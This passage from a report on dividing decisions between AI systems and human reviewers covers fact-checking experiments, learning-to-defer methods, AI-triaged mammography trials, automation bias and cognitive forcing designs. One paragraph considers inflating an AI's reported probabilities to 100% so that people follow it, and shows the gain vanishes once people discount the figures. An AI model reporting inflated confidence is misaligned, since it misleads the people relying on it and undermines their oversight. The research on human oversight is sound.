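| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

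The last policy follows the rule. It beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and people with the AI's probability by 2.6, so dividing the cases achieved complementarity. Nearly all of the gain came from the division. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they decided added only 0.2 points, which could be chance, as expected, since a probability near 50% gives a person little information.

The division also saved labour. When people decided everything with the AI's help, they spent an average of 45 seconds per statement. Under the recommended policy, the average over all statements was 20 seconds, because people never saw the statements on which the AI was confident.

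All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements on which the AI is confident also tend to be easier for people, a tendency the method ignores.

Reduced effort explains little of the participants' poor use of the AI. When they saw the AI's probability, they spent an average of 45 seconds per statement instead of 48, and consulted outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this made participants' own information less accurate by only 0.1 points overall, but by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated very likely false.

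Overconfidence mattered more. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants would have been 1.7 points more accurate if they had weighed their own information properly, but only 0.1 points more accurate if they had weighed the AI's information properly. In an earlier study that Agarwal also led, radiologists instead judged their own abilities fairly well but gave the AI too little weight, so a remedy that works for one group may fail with another.

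A designer might try to make people follow the AI by exaggerating its confidence, for instance by reporting every probability above 75% as 100%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would give 74.7% accuracy if people believed the figures. Once people learned to discount them, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for reporting the AI's actual probabilities.

### What a stronger AI does to the human share

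A new AI changes how often each probability occurs. If $V$ stays the same, an organisation can run the new system on a sample of cases and recalculate the best division without another experiment on people. Agarwal and colleagues did this on 5,000 of the statements, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web search.

The share of statements that the rule gives to people falls from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9% with Sol. The gain in accuracy over letting the AI decide everything falls faster, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Sol's estimates are seldom close to 50%, and most of the statements it leaves to people lie near the edges of the 0.33 to 0.69 range, where people barely beat the AI. People had to check about 20 statements to gain one correct answer with GPT-4o, and would have to check about 35 with Sol.

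Giving people every final decision raises accuracy from the AI's 73.3% to 74.1% with GPT-4o, but lowers it from 86.4% to 83.0% with Sol, even though the calculation assumes that people are as good as before. An organisation that upgraded its AI but kept its review procedure would go from a small benefit to a loss of 34 correct decisions per 1,000, compared with using the AI alone.

This is the strongest quantitative case for substitution. These figures may even understate Sol's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found that in 12 the database was wrong or the statement was ambiguous.

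Nobody tested people working with Sol, which is the projection's main weakness. The projection assumes that they would treat Sol's probabilities just as the 2024 participants treated GPT-4o's. After months with a system that is rarely wrong, people might override it less, which would shrink the loss from giving them the final decision. But the projection may overstate how much people would contribute. The 2024 participants had information that GPT-4o lacked because they could search the web and it could not. Sol can search too, and if it is still uncertain about a statement, a person's web search may not settle it either.

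The participants were also lay people judging politically neutral statements. A professional fact-checker would probably have a higher $V$, so the rule would leave a wider range of cases to people. The numbers 0.33 and 0.69 therefore apply only to this task and these participants, and another organisation would have to measure its own.

Finally, the experiment counted every error equally, as laboratory studies tend to, and this affects which cases the rule gives to the AI. Suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 scans a 2% chance of showing cancer. If it clears them all, it is right 98% of the time but misses 20 cancers. A radiologist might miss only 3 of those cancers but recall 39 healthy women, making 42 errors to the AI's 20. A rule based on accuracy would therefore let the AI decide. But if missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, the AI's errors do about five times as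 much harm as the radiologist's. An organisation can replace accuracy in the method with any outcome it can measure, but someone must first decide how much worse one error is than another. An organisation may also want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, which a later section considers.

### Systems that learn when to defer

Agarwal and colleagues' rule sorts cases only by the AI's probability. Two scans with the same probability may differ in ways that matter to a radiologist, such as an old surgical scar on one that she would recognise at once. Machine-learning researchers have developed systems that use such details to predict when a person will do better than the AI, an approach they call learning to defer.

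For a case $c$, the ideal system sends the case to the person when

$$P(\text{person is right} \mid c) \;\ge\; \max_y P(y \mid c),$$

where the right-hand side is the probability of the likeliest answer $y$. This is again a comparison of the person's expected accuracy with the AI's. A common way to train the system is to treat "send to the person" as one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses. On each training case, the system learns to raise its score for the correct diagnosis. If the person got that case right, it also learns to raise its score for sending the case to the person. In use, it sends the case whenever that score is the highest.

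Training therefore requires a record of the person's answer to each past case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), which extends the approach to several experts, lists missing records and changes in the experts' behaviour and availability among its limitations. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tries to relax these conditions with a system that learns while in use which expert suits which case. In one test, each of three simulated experts knew only some types of image, and the system learned to send images to the experts better suited to them.

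A single expert's accuracy also varies during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper presents a system that learns how an expert's accuracy tends to change over a session and tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right. The system sends the expert fewer cases when the expert seems to be tiring.

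Mou and colleagues compared the method with a system that ignores time, using chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day. The area under the ROC curve, roughly the chance that a system scores a diseased case higher than a healthy one, rose from 0.79 to 0.84. However, they had exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. In a test on everyday photographs, which used the recorded answers of three real people, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest gain could be chance. The results are promising, but no one has yet tried the method with working clinicians.

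The system gets data on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it sends them. If it classifies a radiologist as tired and stops sending her cases, it can't detect that she has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending an occasional case to check.

Delegating cases to the AI also frees people's time, and the benefit depends partly on how they use it. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, simulated ways of dividing the work, using data from an experiment in which people sorted 100 images into ten classes. With enough human time for one judgement per image, the best plan let the AI classify the 64 images that were easiest for it. One person with AI advice handled each of the next 16, and several people worked on each of the hardest 20. This plan scored 19.5 points more than having one unaided person classify each image. Letting the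 AI classify everything gained 8.9 points, and giving one person AI advice on every image gained 11.7.

### Delegation in breast cancer screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a cautious form of delegation, in which the AI's score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms went to a single radiologist.

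*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) compares two groups of almost equal size. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the group with standard double reading. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. They recalled 1,110 women with AI and 1,027 without, a difference that could be due to chance, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same.

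Lund University reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI scheme if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the scheme narrowly met that standard.

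The same abstract reports that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant improvement. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise because screening finds more cancers or because there are fewer interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the improvement came from finding more. Some of those extra cancers would have become dangerous after the two-year follow-up, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have harmed the woman, and researchers can't distinguish the two kinds from two years of follow-up.

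MASAI shows that a clinic can nearly halve its readings without an evident loss of safety. The design can't separate the triage's contribution to the extra detection from that of the marks on the images. It also doesn't show that the AI could clear women by itself, because a radiologist read every scan.

A Spanish trial of 31,301 women did test that. The AI declared low-risk mammograms normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The abstract on cancer.fr reports a 63.6% lower workload than with standard double reading. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that cancer detection rose by more than 15% and recalls by around 14%. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, supports a still larger role for the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that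 AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading in that trial (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

In the Spanish trial, radiologists also double-read every mammogram in the usual way, so they could still find a cancer that the AI had cleared. A clinic that adopted the scheme would lose this safeguard.

### How the rule goes wrong

A calibrated AI that is 99.9% sure is still wrong once in 1,000 cases, and under delegation nobody looks at those cases. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* estimates the effect of delegation in Norway from 99,489 past mammograms that an AI had scored from 1 to 10. If the AI had cleared every scan scored 7 or lower, radiologists would have had 70.8% fewer scans to read. The AI would also have cleared 21 of the 688 women in whom radiologists had found cancer.

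That is one missed cancer in about 3,350 cleared scans, so on accuracy alone the rule would favour the AI. A more cautious threshold helps little. If the AI cleared only scans with scores of 5 or less, radiologists would have to read about 15,000 more scans, and the AI would still clear 15 of the 21 women. Most of the missed cancers get very low scores from the AI, so they are hard to catch by sending radiologists the cases on which it is unsure.

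The clinic could ask radiologists to read a random sample of the cleared scans. A 1% sample, about 700 scans, would have only a one-in-five chance of including any of the 21 cancers. But if a general fault made the AI miss cancer in one of every 50 cleared scans, the sample would contain about 14 missed cancers. Random checks can therefore reveal that the system has broken down, but they can't replace the second reader for individual patients.

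A second danger is that the AI's probabilities stop being accurate. Suppose the topics of the statements change, and the AI is now right on only 75% of the statements to which it gives an 81% chance of being true. The rule still compares 81% with 79%, so people never see these statements. Agarwal and colleagues note that an organisation can recalibrate when its cases change slowly. It needs correct answers for recent cases, including those the AI decided, because otherwise it has no data on the range where it relies on the AI completely. A sudden change, such as a new scanner, may cause harm before anyone has collected enough answers to recalibrate.

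Delegating cases to the AI also changes the mix of cases left for people. In the Norwegian data, screening found cancer in about 7 of every 1,000 mammograms. If the AI cleared the scans with low scores, the rate among the rest would be 23 in 1,000. A radiologist who still expected cancer to be as rare as before might recall too few women.

Agarwal and colleagues' data suggest how much such expectations can affect accuracy. They consider a rule under which the AI decides only the statements it rates as more than 58% likely to be true, and people judge the rest without seeing the AI's probability. Participants who believed that 65% of statements were true judged 61.2% of the remaining statements correctly. The method predicts that this figure would be 65.3% if people knew what share of the remaining statements were true. An organisation that introduces delegation should therefore tell staff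 how the mix of cases has changed.

The organisation should also measure $V$ again after the change. Each participant in the second stage judged only eight statements under each policy, so the results are weak evidence about people who spend every working day on cases that are difficult for the AI. Such people may tire sooner and will lose practice on ordinary cases, which a later section discusses. The new measurements will cover only the cases that still reach people, unless the organisation also sends people some cases that the AI would normally decide.

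## Why reviewers accept wrong AI answers and reject right ones

A delegation rule sends a professional the cases on which a person should do better than the AI, but the professional can still lose that advantage by handling the AI's answer badly. An organisation might try to cure overreliance by making staff more suspicious of the AI, and underreliance by making them trust it more. That helps only if the staff have misjudged how reliable the AI is. Review can go wrong in at least four other ways, and each needs a different remedy:

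- **Anchoring.** The first answer a person sees or gives affects how they read the evidence afterwards. The remedy is to change the order in which they see things.
- **Saving effort.** Checking takes time, and the reviewer decides that it isn't worth it. The remedy is to make checks cheaper, or errors more costly to the reviewer.
- **Misjudged reliability.** People are wrong about how often they or the AI are right, or about which cases each is good at. They need feedback on both.
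- **Rare errors.** A reviewer who has seen hundreds of right answers dismisses a real warning sign. The remedy is to let reviewers meet errors more often.
- **Shared responsibility.** The reviewer assumes that the AI, or whoever runs it, will answer for the result. The remedy is to settle in advance who does.

### What a wrong suggestion does

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists graded correctly. The group sizes come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May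 Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the AI gets right would see no difference between its juniors and its most senior radiologists, though the seniors resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often. (With only five people in the senior group, the size of that advantage is uncertain.)

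The fall from 80% to 20% overstates the harm, because it compares accuracy with correct AI suggestions to accuracy with incorrect ones. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists would have done without the AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to grade anyway.

A pilot study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham did include that baseline. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 cases unaided, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancer cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with it, so they were missing cancers they had found on their own.

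Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on these cases, readers with the AI fixed their gaze slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). These changes are small compared with the near-halving of sensitivity. Less careful looking may explain part of the loss, but some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

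The readers did not copy the AI's false alarms in the same way. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, perhaps because the AI showed a score beside each mark and a low score is reassuring. On one normal mammogram, where the AI's marks had scores of 35% and 10%, the number of readers raising a false alarm fell from six to two. A wrong mark also invites a second look, which a missed cancer with no mark does not. Chen's team advises AI makers to concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms by themselves.

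Training people to use AI does not reliably stop them from accepting its wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

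Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Across all six cases, the first group's first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time and the second group's 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it was right on only about 62% of the other three. This trial also lacked a group without AI, so it can't show how much worse a flawed recommendation is than none. It didn't include physicians who hadn't taken the course either, so the course may still have helped.

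In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from isolated or weakly designed studies, so nobody can yet tell how big the harm is or whether it persists. That is a fair judgement about size, but all three experiments point in the same direction, and in the Nottingham experiment people did worse with AI than they did alone.

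### Whether the machine matters

In a reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that such results may show the effect of wrong information in general rather than a bias towards machines. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might be misled just as often. To settle this, researchers would need to give people the same wrong answer and vary only its apparent source.

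*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had already made that comparison. The researchers gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, along with diagnostic advice that was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI. Accuracy was higher with right advice than with wrong advice, by about 40 percentage points for the radiologists and about 38 for the other doctors. The apparent source of the advice made no detectable difference to accuracy in either group.

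Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much. A survey of how much staff trust a system may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it.

Gaube and colleagues also conclude that some doctors are much more susceptible than others, because 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice and 28% got both cases wrong. But the split would be similar if every radiologist were equally susceptible, with an even chance of resisting each wrong suggestion, since a quarter would then resist both and a quarter neither. A hospital would need many more cases per person to identify the staff who need help.

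A larger experiment did find an effect of the label, though only for one kind of error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had, and all of them then entered their own grade.

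In the harsh version, teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average. The AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers (the raw averages differ by 0.20). In the lenient version, the label made no detectable difference. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the harsh version, although a combined analysis found that the two versions differed.

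Most of the error did not depend on the label. Teachers who thought the 5 came from a colleague corrected only about half of its three-point error, even though the right and wrong answers were already marked in front of them. Both experiments therefore largely support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu: people shift towards any wrong answer they are shown, and sometimes slightly more when it comes from a machine.

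Organisations should worry about wrong AI answers even if a colleague's mistakes are just as persuasive, because doctors see far fewer of a colleague's mistakes before forming their own view. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves. An AI system may show its answer at the start of every case, so the doctor looks for features that fit it. If this anchoring is the main cause of the errors, changing when the answer appears will achieve more than teaching doctors about the weaknesses of AI. The next section examines this change.

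### Who answers for the error

Goulas and colleagues also examined why the AI label mattered. After grading, the teachers rated the ability, responsibility and other qualities of whoever had given the 5. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted statistically for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares overlap because the researchers analysed each quality separately. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

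The result for responsibility fits the idea that people check less when they think someone or something else is responsible for the grade. But it is weak evidence, because the teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade and may have been justifying their choice. The explanation based on ability also fits poorly with the paper's finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions. A better test would vary who is accountable and measure whether the grades change.

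The label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, but no detectable effect among older, less qualified or less confident teachers. The differences between these groups are uncertain. Still, a school should not assume that its keenest users of AI will be its best reviewers.

### When checking is worth the effort

Suppose that an AI is wrong with probability $e$, that a check catches a wrong answer with probability $d$, and that an error which gets through costs the reviewer $L$. A check that costs $c$ pays only if

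$$e \times d \times L > c.$$

The following numbers are invented. A caseworker reviews benefit decisions drafted by an AI. A check takes her 3 minutes and catches 60% of errors. She later spends 100 minutes handling complaints and corrections for each error she lets through. The table shows what happens to 1,000 decisions if she checks only when checking saves her time overall.

| AI's error rate | Later work that one check saves, on average | Does she check? | Wrong decisions that go out |
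|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 minutes | Yes | 40 |
| 6% | 3.6 minutes | Yes | 24 |
| 4% | 2.4 minutes | No | 40 |
| 2% | 1.2 minutes | No | 20 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 6% to 4%, wrong decisions rise from 24 to 40 per 1,000 cases because the caseworker stops checking. The error rate must fall below 2.4% before claimants are better off than they were with the 6% system.

She need not be lazy to behave like this. Below an error rate of 5%, checking takes her more time than it saves, and if an error did no harm beyond those 100 minutes, her employer should want her to stop checking too. But errors also harm claimants, and she doesn't bear that harm. If her employer would spend 1,000 minutes of staff time to prevent one wrong decision, it should want her to check until the error rate falls to 0.5%. Between 0.5% and 5%, the employer wants checks that she has no reason to make, and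 a more accurate AI can bring the error rate into that range.

Telling the reviewer to stay vigilant changes none of the four quantities. Putting the claimant's documents beside the draft might change some of them, since it makes a check quicker and more likely to succeed. The calculation also leaves out right answers that a reviewer wrongly overrides. Including them would make checking even less worthwhile as the AI improves.

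Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a formal model on the same idea. A recruiter sees an AI's signal about a candidate and investigates further only if the signal leaves enough doubt to justify the effort. In the model, investigation always reveals the truth. The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because they investigate everyone, or with a perfect AI, because its signals are always right. With an AI between these extremes, the recruiter accepts some wrong signals without investigating, so a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions.

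He tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and judged whether the candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview, and the last 32 counted towards the results. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was right about 75%, about 85% or all of the time, and they knew which. As the model predicts, recruiters with the 75% system spent longer on each application than those with the 85% system and followed its advice less often.

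The result became well known as evidence that better AI makes people careless and their decisions worse. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the findings "clear and striking", but they look less so in Collins's (2024) critique, *Human-AI collaboration*. Collins calculates from the paper's regressions that both imperfect systems helped, with recruiters right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% system and 74.4% with the 85% system. The difference between the two systems was not statistically significant, though recruiters with the weaker one did significantly better on a score that also counted their confidence.

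Collins also points out that recruiters with the better system would have scored 85% if they had followed it. They lost about 11 points by overriding it, so their main fault was underreliance. They put in less effort, as Dell'Acqua says, but they would have done better with even less effort, by just following the system. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that an employer should buy a worse AI, though it is reasonable evidence that people work less hard with a better one.

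People also cut back on checking without stopping entirely. Like the fact-checkers described earlier, they can check too little to find the AI's errors and still reject its right answers on a hunch.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

When AI errors are rarer, a reviewer's suspicions are also less likely to be right, even if checking takes no time or effort. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer notices something odd about 60% of an AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If the AI is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, she has 60 justified suspicions and 45 unjustified ones, so 57% of her suspicions are right. If it is wrong in only 1% of cases, she has 6 justified suspicions and about 50 unjustified ones, so only 11% are right.

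The reviewer is as good as before at noticing oddities, but she now learns from experience that her doubts are nearly always mistaken, so she will start to want stronger evidence before she overrides the AI. She is right to do so if all errors are equally bad. But if her employer keeps her to catch the rare failure that would do great harm, she is learning to let that failure through.

The experiments on wrong suggestions do not test how reviewers respond when errors are rare, because researchers need enough errors to measure their effect. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, in a quarter of cases in the study by Gaube and colleagues, and in half of the cases for the misled group in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Rarity therefore can't explain why those participants followed bad advice. Reviewers of a system that errs once in 100 cases may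 catch an even smaller share of its errors.

### Rejecting right answers

Professionals also fail to use a great deal of good AI advice, though overreliance gets more attention. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the predictions of a 2019 AI model, and compared their answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The model alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate.

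To find out why, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

$$\text{final log-odds} = 0.88 \times \text{own log-odds} + 0.26 \times \text{evidence from the AI}.$$

The AI's evidence is measured as the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is when the disease is present than when it is absent. If the two sources were independent, both weights should be 1. A radiologist who thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and sees an AI prediction that is nine times more likely with disease than without, should then raise her estimate to 69%. With the weights above, she raises it to only 34%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which compares this experiment with new data on how people update their beliefs, also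 finds that people give the AI too little weight.

A radiologist who gives the AI's prediction too little weight still moves closer to the truth when the prediction points in the right direction, so this mistake alone can't explain why there was no gain. The second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, whereas someone who allowed for the overlap would have lowered them. The AI's predictions therefore helped when the AI was confident that disease was absent and hurt when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

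The radiologists in this experiment seem to have taken the AI seriously but combined its evidence with their own incorrectly, a fault that neither higher pay nor more enthusiasm for AI would correct. Laziness does not fit the results well, because the radiologists took 4% longer with the AI than without it, and financial incentives for accuracy made no significant difference. Distrust does not fit well either, although Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has described radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence" (RSNA, 2025). Only 16% of the participants thought this AI was inaccurate, and they had read about its performance and studied its output for 50 example patients before they began.

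In another experiment, cardiologists kept missing a disease that the AI had correctly flagged. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) had five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Each cardiologist read every scan once with the AI's result and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI flagged all 100 severe cases.

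The cardiologists found 79.4% of the severe cases without the AI and 83.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They missed the disease in about 81 of 500 readings of severe cases with a correct AI flag on the screen. Most of the misses involved a form of the disease in which the pressure difference across the valve, one of the usual measurements, looks too low for a severe case. With the AI, they found 97.4% of the cases with a high pressure difference but only 71.7% of those with a low one.

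Some caution was reasonable, because the AI also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases. A cardiologist who accepted every flag would have missed no severe cases but would have called those 18 severe. Severe disease is much less common in ordinary practice than in this sample, so a larger share of the flags would be false there. The cardiologists may have applied the level of doubt that suits their clinics to the experiment.

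Playford and colleagues blame long-standing reporting habits, pointing to one experienced cardiologist whose results did not improve. When they left that person out, the improvement in the other four became statistically significant, but they chose to do so after seeing the results. The AI's maker sponsored the study and employs one of the researchers. It would have preferred to see a significant improvement in diagnosis, which makes the failure to find one more credible.

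The cardiologists also finished 24% faster with the AI, so they evidently used it, perhaps to confirm what they already thought. But they still rejected it on the cases where they most needed it, a problem that a clinic would miss if it judged the system only by reading times.

### How acceptance changes with use

Most of these experiments lasted one session or a few. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it reported a clot and 97% of the time when it did not. They rejected 30% of the reported clots at first, but only 12% by the second year. Individuals still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the reported clots and others accepting nearly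 all.

The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right and no longer underrelied on it. It could equally mean that they had stopped checking its findings. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but it is too crude a measure to reveal a modest rise in wrong diagnoses. To tell the two explanations apart, the hospitals would need to know how many of the clots that radiologists stopped rejecting were real.

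## Choosing when and how to show the AI's answer

If doctors look for features that fit whatever answer they see first, a hospital can hide the AI's answer until the doctor has recorded their own. Designers can also choose whether the answer appears on every case or only on request, and whether it comes with an explanation or a signal of how far to trust it. Or the system can offer evidence without an answer. These choices are attractive because none of them requires a better AI, and researchers have tested most of them on professionals. Having the doctor judge first is the best-known remedy, but it has done worse in these tests than its reputation suggests.

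### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes the person think before accepting the AI's answer, for example by asking them to record their own judgement first. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor about to settle on the first plausible diagnosis. Cognitive forcing takes place at the moment of decision, unlike a course on cognitive biases.

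In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people rarely study each AI answer and its explanation. They thought people instead form a general view of how good the AI is and follow or ignore it on that basis. If so, an explanation can't help people spot an error unless something makes them read it.

The experiment used 199 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately and some had no AI. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

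- They chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their choice.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They waited 30 seconds for it, while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

People using the forcing designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, but they still followed some on meals they would have got right alone. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and these designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. An employer might therefore see the least improvement in the staff who most need it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studies similar designs for AI-assisted writing, adds that too much disruption can lower performance.

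These participants were lay people with little at stake. A recent trial directly tested the separate question of whether judging first protects a professional whose AI has started to fail.

### Judging first when the AI fails

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The group included 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. The researchers told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Half saw the AI's answer before hearing each recording. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

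The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture of the sound wave also came from different recordings, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, participants were right only when they rejected its answer, so they accepted 42% of its wrong answers in the last block.

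In the last block, the group that judged first got 52% right and the group that saw the AI's answer first got 65%, although Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that judging first would help. The reported spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points for this gap, so judging first may have done no harm but is unlikely to have helped much.

Participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were about as accurate in their first answers throughout, so they often gave up a right answer. Their confidence in those first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, which suggests that they blamed themselves for the growing number of disagreements.

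Given what the researchers had told them, this was not unreasonable. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the AI is

$$\frac{0.96 \times 0.20}{0.96 \times 0.20 + 0.04 \times 0.80} \approx 0.86.$$

She should defer to the AI in about six out of seven disagreements. Judging first ensures she notices the disagreement but gives her no reason to think the AI is wrong.

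The number of disagreements does give her a reason. On the same assumptions, she should disagree with a 96% accurate AI in about two cases out of ten. If the AI is always wrong, she will disagree with it in eight. Yet only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported a decline in reliability unprompted, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. People absorbed in one case after another don't keep count, but an organisation that records its doctors' first judgements can use software to track how often they disagree with the AI.

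The trial has clear limits. Every participant faced the same rapid decline in one sitting, and few real faults make an AI wrong every time. The result of the last block is hard to interpret because either the mismatched sound and picture or the AI's errors could have produced it. More than a third of the participants were students, and nobody could examine a patient for other clues. On the other hand, real faults may be subtler than this one, and doctors in a clinic are also busy and tired.

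### Judging first when the AI is strong

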